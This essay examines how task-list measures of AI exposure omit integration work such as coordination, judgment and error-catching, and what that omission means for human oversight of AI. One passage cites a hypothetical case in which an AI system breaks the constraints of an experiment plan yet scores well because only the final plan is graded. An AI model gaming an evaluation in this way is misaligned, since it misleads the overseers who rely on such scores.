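# Does dividing work into tasks hide the skills that human oversight of AI depends on?

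## Tasks, integration work and human oversight

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a worker or a machine will do each one. AI developers and employers have adopted this approach, estimating an AI system's effect on an occupation by listing the occupation's tasks and marking the ones the system can handle. One objection is that a job also contains work that connects the tasks, such as noticing that two finished pieces cannot both be right, and that the lists seldom include this work. The objection also applies to human oversight, because laws and company policies rely on people to watch AI systems and correct their mistakes, and those people may need the abilities that the lists leave out.

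### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capacity to perform tasks. Drafting a letter, for example, is a task that draws on the skill of writing well. A task done by a worker one year can be done by a machine the next, so on this view technology takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. At airports, check-in machines now hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do. The agents' job still exists, but its tasks have changed, and computers now help them find stranded passengers other flights.

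The approach owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003). They took a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could do. They concluded that the computers of the time could do "routine" tasks, those a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules. They then matched US government job descriptions with employment records from 1960 to 1998. In industries that computerised quickly, workers did less routine work and more problem-solving and complex communication. The model accounts for sixty percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that contribution comes from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would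 miss.

Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), turned this into a general model. An economy makes a single final good from a range of tasks, ordered from simplest to most complex. Workers of low, middle and high skill differ in how productive they are at each task, machines can compete with them, and each task goes to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. Firms may therefore use workers for tasks that machines can do. Nissan, for example, used many robots to build cars in Japan and far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. When machines become the cheapest option for some of the tasks in the middle, the workers who did them move to neighbouring tasks that suit them less well, and their wages may fall even as total output rises. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) also allow for inventions that make workers or machines better at what they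 already do, and for inventions that create new tasks.

The 2011 model uses a formula to combine the finished tasks into the final good, so nobody has to do the combining. This matters a good deal for oversight. The output of each task depends only on the labour and machinery assigned to it. This simplification is sensible for explaining wages across a whole economy, but it causes trouble when someone applies the model to a real workplace, where a person has to fit the pieces together. The model includes that person's work only if fitting the pieces together is itself one of the tasks.

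Autor thinks some bundles of tasks cannot be separated without "a substantial drop in quality". His example is a technical-support line where the technician knows only what is on the screen. The software looks up the known faults, the technician makes polite conversation, and the caller's problem stays unsolved. Economists have therefore recognized the problem, and the objection applies less to their theory than to the task lists people base on it.

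### Integration work

Integration work is the coordination, judgment and error-catching that turn separate tasks into a usable result. Coordination means deciding who does what, in what order and with what information. Judgment means deciding whether a piece of work is correct and fit for use. Error-catching means noticing that something has gone wrong, often without being asked.

"Judgment" is the most ambiguous of these words. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that people use it for distinct things, including preference-setting, which means specifying goals and payoffs. An insurance director who would rather overpay ten honest customers than refuse one is setting preferences, while a clerk assessing whether a receipt is genuine is using the kind of judgment that integration work involves. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) calls what the clerk does evaluation and distinguishes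 it from execution, the production of a first version of an output.

Before the debate about AI, the sociologist Anselm Strauss described work that joins other work. In *Creating Sociological Awareness*, a collection that includes his essay on the division of labour, he called it articulation work, using "articulation" in the sense of a joint. He had spent years observing hospitals. When a heart patient arrives in the surgical recovery room, staff must make ten or twenty connections between the patient's body and machines. Nurses, technicians and a physician each make the ones they are skilled at, while others wait their turn at the foot of the bed. Each connection is one worker's task. Getting the right people there in the right order is also work, and Strauss classed it as "a supra-type of work" because it organises the other tasks.

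For hospitals, he also listed "error work" as a type separate from articulation work, so integration work as defined above is broader than his articulation work. He also observed that, except in very standard projects, people cannot know all the tasks a project involves until they look back over it, because unexpected events keep altering them. If that is right, even a carefully compiled list will have gaps if it is drawn up in advance. But the exception matters, because a good deal of office work is fairly standard.

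Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, distinguished explicit articulation work, which an organisation assigns to a coordinator, from implicit articulation work, which people do unasked. His example of the implicit kind was a research project's secretary, invaluable and usually unsung. Three decades later the software engineer Tanya Reilly described much the same thing in her own field and called it glue work. In her talk, an engineer discovers that a neighbouring team is solving a different problem, gets the two teams to agree, writes guides for new colleagues and unblocks a programmer by sorting out a three-week email muddle. The programmer is promoted for the code, but the engineer is not, because the company sees no technical contribution in her work. Reilly combined several true stories into this one, so it illustrates a pattern that engineers recognised but is not evidence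 of how common it is. Glue work also includes mentoring and planning, which go beyond integration work. The clearest overlap is "noticing the things that got dropped", an item in Reilly (2020), *Optimizing the 'glue work' in your team*.

Researchers have since applied Strauss's term to teams of people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work with little direction. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, a survey of such teams in science, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define articulation work as organising, assigning, sequencing, integrating and repairing tasks that depend on one another. They warn that success on a task can hide a failure in the workflow around it. In their example, an AI system breaks the constraints while planning an experiment but still scores well because only the finished plan is scored. The example is hypothetical, based on the design of an existing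 test.

AI can also add to the integration work in a job. Fox and colleagues, cited by Çögenli (2026) in *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, use the term "patchwork" for the calibration, troubleshooting and repair done by frontline workers who work with automation.

### Oversight

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a system's work, judge it, and are able to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation gives particular people the role and trains them for it. They include detecting inaccurate outputs, spotting malicious manipulation and judging whether a result is fair among the activities of oversight. An overseer needs enough understanding to see when something must be done and enough control to do it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of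 high-risk systems.

Human oversight covers two rather different jobs. Some overseers check each output, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a patient before anyone acts on it. Others supervise a whole process, such as a developer who tracks a system's accuracy over thousands of scans and has it retrained when accuracy falls. One system can have both kinds of overseer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a medical AI system, where one person might monitor the technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals evaluate individual results.

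The person who checks outputs generally has to know the subject, though a process supervisor may not. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the oversight role usually falls either to domain experts or to people trained to detect AI failures, and that the human's work becomes more supervisory as a system automates more.

### What a claims handler notices

Suppose an insurance company describes a claims handler's job as four tasks: reading the claim, checking the cover, computing the payment and writing the letter. The handler reads a claim from a driver whose car has a crushed rear door, and the street and time seem familiar. She goes back to a claim from the week before, in which another policyholder reported a wrecked bicycle, and sees that both describe the same accident. Each policyholder blames the other.

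Of the four tasks, reading is the closest to what she did, but a system could read each claim and extract every name, date and sum correctly without ever comparing one claim with another. The other three tasks would not have revealed the problem either, because both policies were valid, the payments were right for the damage reported and the letters were clear. Someone could carry out all four tasks perfectly on both claims and still leave the company paying two people whose stories contradict each other. She noticed the contradiction because she had read both files herself and remembered the earlier one.

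The company could fix this by adding a fifth line, "compare with other claims", and software would do the comparing better than she does, across every file the company holds. The next oddity will be something else, though, such as a garage invoice dated on a public holiday or a letter suggesting that the claimant has not understood what he signed. The company could add "notice anything wrong", but it could not give that task to a separate person, because the noticing happens while doing the other tasks.

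Listing noticing as a task also raises the problem of how to weight it. A simple exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's task list AI could do or speed up. If an AI system can do all four of the original tasks, the score is 100 percent. Adding noticing as a fifth task that the system cannot do lowers it to 80 percent. The lower score describes the job better, but it still gives noticing the same weight as writing a letter, even though noticing takes no time on most days and on a few days is worth more than everything else she does.

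Suppose the company now gives the four tasks to the system and keeps the handler as overseer. If she checks each output, she sees one claim at a time, with a correct payment and a decent letter. If she supervises the whole process, she sees weekly totals and the share of claims refused, and a conflict between two stories would barely change either figure. Either way, she no longer makes the comparison she used to make when she read everything.

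### Three links and two claims

The argument against task lists depends on three claims: that the lists omit integration work or misstate its weight, that people who oversee AI depend on the ability to do integration work, and that organising work by such lists weakens that ability. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

Task lists omit less integration work than the claims example suggests. Autor and colleagues included resolving a discrepancy among their sample tasks in 2003. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the source of many task lists, contains ratings for monitoring, inspecting and evaluating information against standards, as Gan points out. Gan's complaint is narrower: measures of exposure assess whether a machine can perform a task, but not what the human contributes once it does. The dispute is then about how much integration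 work the lists capture and how the scoring treats it.

Overseers might also manage without these skills. Someone trained to recognise AI failures may catch them without ever having handled a claim, and a mechanical check is enough for some errors. Oversight may also work poorly whoever does it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Green's survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight required. If that holds for experienced staff as well, losing integration skill would do less harm than the charge implies, because their oversight gave less protection in the first place.

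The task model itself most directly opposes the idea that dividing up work weakens these skills. Autor and colleagues argued that as machines take over repetitive work, employers want more people who can respond to discrepancies and coordinate others, and their figures up to 1998 fit that expectation. But those figures concern machines that followed explicit rules, and they measure how much of such work employers wanted, not how people become good at it. Gan suggests that much of the ability to evaluate comes from execution, as junior workers produce things, run into errors and learn what a correct output requires. If AI takes over the producing, fewer people learn to judge, and the shortage appears only when the missing juniors would have become seniors. Gan says this prediction is untested. Complacency in people who only monitor, or the fading of skills that experienced workers already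 have, would do the same damage faster.

Omission is a measurement claim, the claim that the list describes the work badly. Dependence and weakening together make a causal claim, that acting on the list damages oversight. The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A company may have a poor list and not use it, so that its claims handlers go on reading whole files. Another may have an excellent list that includes noticing, and still divide the work so that no one reads two claims in a row. In that case the division harms oversight, and a better list would not fix it. Researchers can test the measurement claim by watching people work and comparing what they do with the list. Testing the causal claim requires comparing people whose work an employer has divided up with people whose work stayed whole, and if Gan is right about how evaluators learn, that comparison would have to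 run for years.

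## How a job becomes a list of tasks and then a score

An insurance company can write its own list of a claims handler's tasks, but researchers comparing hundreds of occupations need lists compiled the same way for all of them. For the United States, they mostly use O*NET, whose staff and the workers they survey decide which tasks go on each list. A person or an AI model then judges how much AI could help with each task, and the average of those judgments is the occupation's exposure score.

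### Where the task statements come from

A task statement is a single line, such as "Maintain equipment, making repairs or modifications when necessary", which O*NET's *Task Statements* lists for sheet metal workers. The current file has 18,796 of these lines, about twenty for each of 923 occupations, and each belongs to only one occupation. Occupation analysts first filled the database, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*, and surveys of workers and experts have updated it since.

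O*NET described its survey in a request for permission to continue it from 2024 to 2027. A contractor starts from a list of roughly 18 million workplaces, samples those in industries where an occupation is common, and then samples workers inside them. For rare or new occupations, it can instead recruit experts who have at least a year in the occupation and five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. The contractor wants twenty completed copies of each of three questionnaires, and considers stopping once it is sure of getting fifteen. Response rates have been falling, so the programme now relies more on experts. For the sheet metal workers' line, 51 people answered.

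Respondents judge whether each task is relevant to their own job and how important it is. O*NET classes a task as core if at least 67 percent of respondents say it is relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. Every other task is supplemental, including any that too few respondents find relevant, however important it is to the people who do it. This makes it harder for integration work to count as core when a team leaves it to one member. Reilly's engineer got two teams to agree on the problem they were solving, which most of her colleagues did not do. Even if that work had been listed as a separate task, it could easily have been classed as supplemental.

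The task list also goes out of date. O*NET updates about 100 occupations a year, according to SkillTRAN (2025), a vendor of occupational software, and at that rate a full round would take nine years. The database as a whole changes more often. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review for Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, reports that O*NET has re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. But if AI changed a job this year from producing work to checking it, that job's task list might not reflect the change for some time.

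### The 2023 rubric

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from OpenAI, is the source of the scores that most later work uses. For each task, a rater judges whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. The task is E1 if an LLM could do this through an ordinary chat window, E2 if it could do so only with additional software built around it, and E0 if it could not do so either way.

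Quality counts as equal when "a third party, typically the recipient of the output" would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. This is a reasonable test for a single letter. But in the case of the two drivers' claims, each policyholder would have received a correct, polite letter and had nothing to object to. The fault showed only when the two letters were compared, which neither recipient could do.

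The team and a group of annotators rated O*NET's "detailed work activities", short phrases that several occupations can share, and some of its tasks. They mostly did not know which occupation an activity came from. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task along with its occupation. The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed 65.6 percent of the time.

An occupation's score, called beta, comes from a simple formula:

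beta = (share of tasks rated E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks rated E2)

Take a job with ten one-hour tasks, of which four are E1, three are E2 and three are E0. Its beta is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55, but this is not a forecast that AI will do 55 percent of the job. Halving the time spent on the E1 tasks saves two of the ten hours. Halving the E2 tasks as well, once someone has built the software, raises the saving to three and a half hours. These are minimum savings, since E1 and E2 mean "at least half", but they are well below 55 percent.

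That calculation weights all ten tasks equally, whereas Eloundou and colleagues usually count a core task twice as much as a supplemental one. If the three E0 tasks are core and the rest supplemental, the same ten ratings give 0.42. If the three E0 tasks are supplemental and the rest core, they give 0.65. O*NET's 67 percent rule can therefore change the score substantially even when the ratings of what AI can do stay the same.

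The team estimated that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed.

### What the average assumes

Moving any one task from E0 to E1 adds 0.1 to the ten-task job's score. Suppose one of the three E0 tasks is checking finished files before the company pays. If AI halves the time the other work takes, files may reach the checker twice as fast, and the company then depends on her to judge whether the extra output is any good. If the E0 task were ordering stationery instead, the score would still be 0.55. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that averaging may wrongly imply a linear production structure, in which each task contributes to output separately.

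Eloundou and colleagues, whose paper did most to popularise scoring task lists, wrote that it was unclear whether occupations could be entirely broken down into tasks, and whether doing so left out skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". They also noted that some tasks have to be finished before others can start. They said their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown misrepresented how most work gets done.

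Their results partly support the charge and partly count against it. Human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight or judgment, such as making decisions, and tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings. These tasks are on the list, so the difficulty was in rating integration work, not in finding it. But occupations for which O*NET rates critical thinking as important tended to get lower scores, so the method reflected judgment to some extent, at least at the level of whole occupations and with the models of 2023.

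### Newer models as raters

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but having newer models rate the tasks again does not settle the scores, because those models disagree. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the tasks using the same rubric and task descriptions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's account of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on the model. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. All three models came out in 2025, so progress in AI cannot explain much of the gap.

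The choice of rater also affects research that uses the scores. In one of the team's analyses, the estimates for US counties went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive when they switched models. Yin and her co-authors call the approach circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring.

The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as early support for the view that task lists fail where tacit knowledge, relationships and judgment matter most. The pattern fits that view but is weak evidence for it, because models can only disagree about tasks on the list, and their disagreement cannot show what the list omits. The disagreement over mixed occupations could also have a simpler explanation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, point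 out that one O*NET line can bundle very different activities, as in "diagnose and repair heating systems". A model will rate that line as exposed if it bases the rating on the diagnosis, but not if it bases it on the repair.

Asking people to judge real output avoids the circularity and gives much better evidence than a model's opinion of itself. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had AI models carry out examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. Raters thought a manager would accept 60 percent of the outputs without edits. But each rating covers the response to a single task, so the study could not show whether two acceptable outputs contradicted each other.

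### Scores from observed use

Another approach is to look at what people already do with AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes an Economic Index that matches samples of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 24 percent of conversations. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a label for what each conversation produced.

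In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic turned this data into a score called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude and if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2. Covered tasks get full weight where Claude does the work automatically and half weight where it assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. For computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of tasks were feasible for an LLM in theory, and Claude covered 33 percent.

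The task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has the highest possible rating in the 2023 data. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that an LLM could in theory speed it up, but they had not seen Claude do it. They list legal constraints and human verification steps among the reasons why use can lag behind feasibility. The example bears directly on oversight because authorising a refill also means that somebody takes responsibility for deciding that this patient should have more of this drug, and that decision may be the shortest part of the task.

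Observed use is a better guide than opinion to what is happening now, but it is still measured against the task list. Someone who asks Claude whether two claims describe the same accident is doing integration work, but the index can only count it under the closest O*NET task. A task rated E0 in 2023 cannot count, however often people now use Claude for it.

### An index built to be re-run

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tried to fix several of these faults with an openly released index. Seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 tasks. Each model gets recent news and research about the task and O*NET survey data on the occupation, including how much responsibility workers have for other people's safety and how much exactness matters. The model must split the task into two to five subtasks and rate the whole task by the subtask that takes up most of the time.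 One version of the index adjusts how much each model's ratings count to fit observed use of Claude. Anyone can re-run the procedure as AI changes.

In the adjusted version, the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The seven models' average scores still ranged from about 0.21 to 0.37, a much narrower spread than Yin and colleagues found.

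The biggest difference from the 2023 scores came from the half weight on E2. That weight is a choice, because nobody can determine from data how much credit a task deserves for software that does not exist yet. The table shows how changing the weight affects the ten-task job and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Weight on E2 | Ten-task job | Workers above 0.5, Eloundou and colleagues | Workers above 0.5, Mouchel and colleagues (adjusted) |
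|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 0.70 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

More workers count as highly exposed under the new index than under the old one when future software gets no credit, but fewer do when it gets half credit or more.

The subtask rule is meant to deal with tasks whose parts matter unequally, and it bases the rating on the part that takes longest. For the claims handler, that would be reading and writing, so the moment when she recognised the street would not affect the rating. Choosing the longest part makes sense for measuring time saved, but it is a poor way to find the step that everything else depends on.

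### The separable task as the unit

All of these occupational measures still divide work into separable tasks. Mouchel and colleagues look inside the task but give each task one rating. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga go further, breaking O*NET's tasks into 23,850 smaller pieces and rating each for the thinking it demands, its physical difficulty and the rules that restrict AI. Their scale has a level for "contextual judgment", where two workers may produce different but equally valid outputs, so judgment inside a task does get a rating. But dividing work into smaller pieces creates more connections between them, which the ratings don't cover.

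*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses job postings instead of O*NET's occupations and finds that exposure differs by seniority within the same occupation. This is useful for studying oversight because senior staff usually do more of the checking, but a posting is also a written description of a job and can leave out the same things as O*NET. Demirer and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues review, come closest to dropping the assumption that tasks are separable. They model a job as a sequence of steps and take into account which steps are next to each other. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects instead of using a task list, but it does not score occupations.

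### The case for the scores

The simplest defence of the scores is that they measure what their makers said they would. Eloundou and colleagues described beta as an estimate of technical feasibility, not a prediction of how fast companies would adopt LLMs. On this view, beta can't be faulted for leaving out the claims handler's alertness, which it was not meant to measure.

A common unit also lets researchers compare countries. Murugan and colleagues combined exposure scores with employment data for 141 countries and found Luxembourg 2.6 times as exposed as Burundi. Their scores came from a list of nearly 30,000 Polish tasks, which shows that the method can work outside O*NET. A country whose score was 0.10 higher had about twelve times as much Claude use per person. Exposure may not be the cause, since richer countries have both more office work and better access to AI, but a measure that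 was mostly noise would be unlikely to correlate this well with adoption.

The record is weaker for jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory compared exposure with the US government's employment projections. Occupations with more observed exposure had slightly lower projected growth, by 0.6 percentage points for every ten points of coverage, but the 2023 beta alone showed no such relationship. This weakens the case for using beta to predict which jobs will shrink, though it was never offered for that purpose.

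The defence covers a researcher who ranks occupations or countries, because an error that affects every occupation in a similar way does little harm to a ranking, but not an employer who scores a single job and then hands the exposed tasks to a machine. The employer needs to know what will go wrong between the remaining tasks, and an average of separate ratings doesn't show that. Lund and colleagues found that people who reuse the scores often leave out the limits stated in 2023. An insurance manager who reads that claims handling scores 0.55 is unlikely to see the sentence about tacitly required skills.

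## What task databases record of coordination, judgment and checking

O*NET, the database behind most exposure scores, contains plenty of coordination, judgment and checking. Its entry for registered nurses has 27 task statements, including "Observe nurses and visit patients to ensure proper nursing care", which means checking other people's work, and one that begins "Consult and coordinate with healthcare team members". The entry for editors includes "Review and approve proofs submitted by composing room prior to publication production" and "Supervise and coordinate work of reporters and other editors".

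O*NET also rates each occupation as a whole on a fixed set of descriptors. Some are work activities that many occupations share, such as monitoring processes or judging the quality of things and people, and others describe the conditions of the job. Of the people O*NET surveyed about nursing, 58 percent called coordinating or leading others "extremely important", and 57 percent called the consequence of an error "extremely serious". Canada's official taxonomy also includes consequence of error, which ESDC's *Work Context* defines as the impact of a worker's mistake that "was not readily correctable". Of O*NET's respondents for editors, 52 percent reported very high responsibility for the results of other workers.

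O*NET rates an ability, problem sensitivity, that comes close to what the claims handler did when she recognised the street. It defines this as the ability "to tell when something is wrong or is likely to go wrong", without having to solve the problem. Problem sensitivity is second on the list of abilities for nurses and fourteenth of sixteen for editors.

### Why exposure scores rarely use the ratings

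Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. The review was meant to help the centre that maintains O*NET, where Lewis works, decide what measures of its own to publish. Most of the studies estimated AI's effect on single tasks and combined the results into a figure for the occupation. A smaller group used knowledge, skills and abilities, or job advertisements. Putka and his co-authors argue that focusing narrowly on tasks may overstate AI's effect, because it ignores parts of job performance that industrial psychologists have studied for decades. HumRRO, the research organisation where Putka and Voss work, gives collaboration and helping others as examples.

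Task statements are a practical choice because a rater can judge whether an LLM would halve the time it takes to review a proof, but that question doesn't apply to the consequence of error, which takes no time. O*NET's *Work Context* file also attaches its values to occupations rather than tasks. Anyone who wanted the seriousness of errors to lower an exposure score would have to decide by how much, without guidance from the ratings. Mouchel and colleagues partly solved this problem by showing some of the ratings to the models that scored the tasks.

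Putka and colleagues recommend that O*NET consider up to 16 indices, four of them about contextual performance, psychologists' term for behaviour such as cooperating and helping. O*NET is also extending the ratings themselves. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), a future release will describe the context of work with 81 elements instead of 57, adding digital collaboration, workload demands and electronic performance monitoring.

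### How much of the job each task takes up

A listed task can still count for very little if it gets a low weight. The 2023 scores gave core tasks double weight. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, replaced this with an estimate of how much of a worker's labour each task takes up.

O*NET's questionnaire asks workers whether they do a task and, if they do, how often, on a seven-step scale. Bouquet and Sheffi turned each step into a number of times per year, so that "daily" became 260 and "hourly or more" became 2,080. Workers who never do the task counted as zero. Averaging over all respondents gave the expected yearly count for each task, and the share followed from a division:

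share of a task = its yearly count ÷ the yearly counts of all the occupation's tasks added together

They did this for 12,495 tasks. The median occupation had 19 tasks, and on average an occupation's top three tasks took about 31 percent of the labour.

The method gives an odd result for the claims handler, because the more closely the weights follow frequency, the less a rare task counts. Suppose she reads claims and checks cover several times a day (780 times a year each), computes payments and writes letters daily (260 each), and finds two claims in conflict a few times a year (4). The yearly counts add up to 2,084, so noticing conflicts gets 0.2 percent of the weight. If an AI system can do the other four tasks, her exposure is 99.8 percent, compared with 80 percent under equal weights.

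O*NET has no data on how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assumed that every task in an occupation lasts equally long. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. Better data on duration would help with an annual audit, but would still give little weight to the claims handler's recognition of the street, which took a second or two. Weighting tasks by time suits their aim of measuring labour costs, but for oversight it would be better to weight each task by the loss that follows when nobody does it.

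Their figures also suggest that AI could affect work involving other people, contrary to a common assumption. Using the 2023 ratings, they found that tasks an LLM could speed up only with extra software made up about 40 percent of labour, and that these were mostly non-routine and interpersonal office tasks. The work with no exposure was disproportionately manual work and non-routine work with people. So the task list already includes a good deal of office coordination, rated as work AI could speed up.

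### Scoring the statements for execution and evaluation

Gan had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, score all 19,265 task statements in a 2021 edition of O*NET by whether the worker produces something or judges something. Scores run from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution. The model received each statement without the occupation it came from.

The rubric scores whether a task is doing or judging, regardless of how routine it is. Entering a patient's details into a record system scores 95 and performing a complex heart operation scores 90, since both are doing, despite the difference in difficulty. Inspecting each weld against a specification scores 12 and deciding which grant proposals to fund scores 5, since both are judging. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counted twice.

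That average, written as a share, was 0.68 across 798 occupations and 0.62 across the 400 white-collar ones. These figures mean that the typical statement leans towards production, though not overwhelmingly, and that judgment makes up a substantial part of what O*NET lists. They are not shares of working time. Insurance underwriters averaged 0.30 and oral surgeons 0.81.

Gan separately scored whether a current AI model could do the tasks in the same statements, and the results don't fit a simple contrast between machine production and human judgment. Checking finished work for spelling and format is almost entirely evaluation, and Gan gave AI 90 out of 100 for it. Observing nurses and visiting patients is just as much evaluation, but Gan gave AI 5, so checking a ward evidently requires different things of the checker than checking a text does.

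Because an AI model did the scoring, Gan had four people score a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's scores or each other's. The model's scores correlated 0.81 with their average, where 1 would be a perfect match. The people agreed with each other much less. A pair of them differed by about 24 points on a typical statement, and the four people's average scores ranged from 55.5 to 74.3. Gan then left out each person in turn, and the model always predicted the average of the other three better than the person left out did. He treats the score as near the middle of what people think, not as the truth about a task.

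Disagreement on that scale suggests that some of the statements are themselves hard to score. One O*NET statement for nurses, "Administer medications to patients and monitor patients for reactions or side effects", combines execution and evaluation, and two sensible readers could score it differently. Under the rubric, the model is meant to score the dominant act, so where that act is production, the score mostly leaves out the checking done as part of it. The audit could not detect this, or work missing from the list altogether, because the human coders read the same statements.

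Gan also checked the new score against O*NET's own ratings. He built one measure from the ratings for evaluating information against standards, judging quality, monitoring, inspecting, guiding subordinates, coaching and giving advice, and compared it with employment growth from 2019 to 2025 in 335 white-collar occupations. Growth had a correlation of +0.41 with the combined measure and −0.22 with the execution share. Adding the execution share to the combined measure explained only 0.6 percentage points more of the variation in growth between occupations. In a version with more controls, the execution share added 1.1 points and the combined measure added 5.8.

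Gan concludes that the advantage of his score is that it gives every task a value he can compare with the task's AI score. The comparison with O*NET's existing information partly weakens and partly supports the case against task lists. O*NET has long included information about judgment and checking that is a better guide to which occupations grew than a new score derived from the task statements, but most exposure scores don't use it.

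The faster growth of evaluation-heavy work is weak evidence about AI because it was under way well before anyone used chatbots for that work. Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in every period Gan examined from 2012 onwards, with no break after 2022, and most of the difference was between broad families of occupations.

### What field researchers saw

O*NET can reveal only a little of what it leaves out. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) pointed out that every use of the database relies on the descriptors its designers chose. Finding the rest requires watching people work.

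Julian Orr studied photocopier technicians at Xerox and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company's manuals led technicians step by step from a symptom to a repair. One could write a good task list from these manuals, but Orr found that much of the work was on problems they didn't cover. When one machine's error codes didn't match the way it was failing, a technician and a specialist spent hours running it and telling each other about earlier failures until they had an explanation that accounted for everything. Technicians swapped such stories over breakfast and lunch too, which helped them recognise faults that only their colleagues had met. They also looked after the customers, who had to learn what to report and how.

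In a list of tasks, "diagnose faults" would cover the hours at the machine, and "talk to customers" would cover some of the rest. The breakfasts are harder to list. They made the diagnosis possible, but would look like time off to anyone drawing up the list.

Lucy Suchman argued in *Making Work Visible* (1995) that people tend to describe work more simply the further they are from it, and that the better service workers do their jobs, the less the people they serve notice. O*NET partly avoids the first problem by asking workers themselves about their tasks, but it is less protected from the second. Its questionnaire invites workers to add tasks missing from the list, and the August 2026 release updated the "emerging tasks" drawn from these answers for 49 occupations. However, people are unlikely to add something they no longer notice doing.

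In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, the sociologist who developed the concept of articulation work, argued that no work is invisible in itself. Whether it is visible depends on who is looking and what they count. Nurses, for example, worked in full view, but managers treated their work as part of the background. Nurses at the University of Iowa responded by compiling a classification of what nurses do, so that hospitals and researchers would recognise it. Star and Strauss saw the benefit, but noted that an administrator can time, price and cut whatever appears on the list, so workers may have good reasons to leave some of their integration work off it.

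Work with AI seems to be producing more of this kind of labour. Çögenli studied 843 turns of conversation in which a founder without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant. One analysis, done with Claude, centred on "continuity labour", the effort of keeping such a collaboration usable from one session to the next. A second analysis of the same conversation, done with ChatGPT, centred on a different concept, so continuity labour is one interpretation of a single case.

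These studies are good evidence that such work exists, but they don't reliably show how much there is. Orr followed technicians at one company, decades ago, and none of the researchers compared their observations with an O*NET entry line by line. Making that comparison for a few occupations would take fairly little work, and without it we can only guess how much O*NET leaves out.

### Whether the skills are worth anything

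The best evidence that integration work is valuable, and that its absence from the scores therefore matters, comes from the economist David Deming. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) measures how much social skill each occupation demands by averaging four O\*NET ratings, for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Between 1980 and 2012, occupations that demanded a lot of social skill grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of US employment, while those that demanded a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also found that the return to a worker's own social skills was higher in the 2000s than it had been for an earlier generation.

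In his explanation, people in a team do best when each takes the tasks they are relatively good at, but trading tasks takes effort because they have to agree who does what and fit the results together. Social skill reduces that effort. On this account, coordination makes the division of tasks worthwhile, which is a different role from being one more task.

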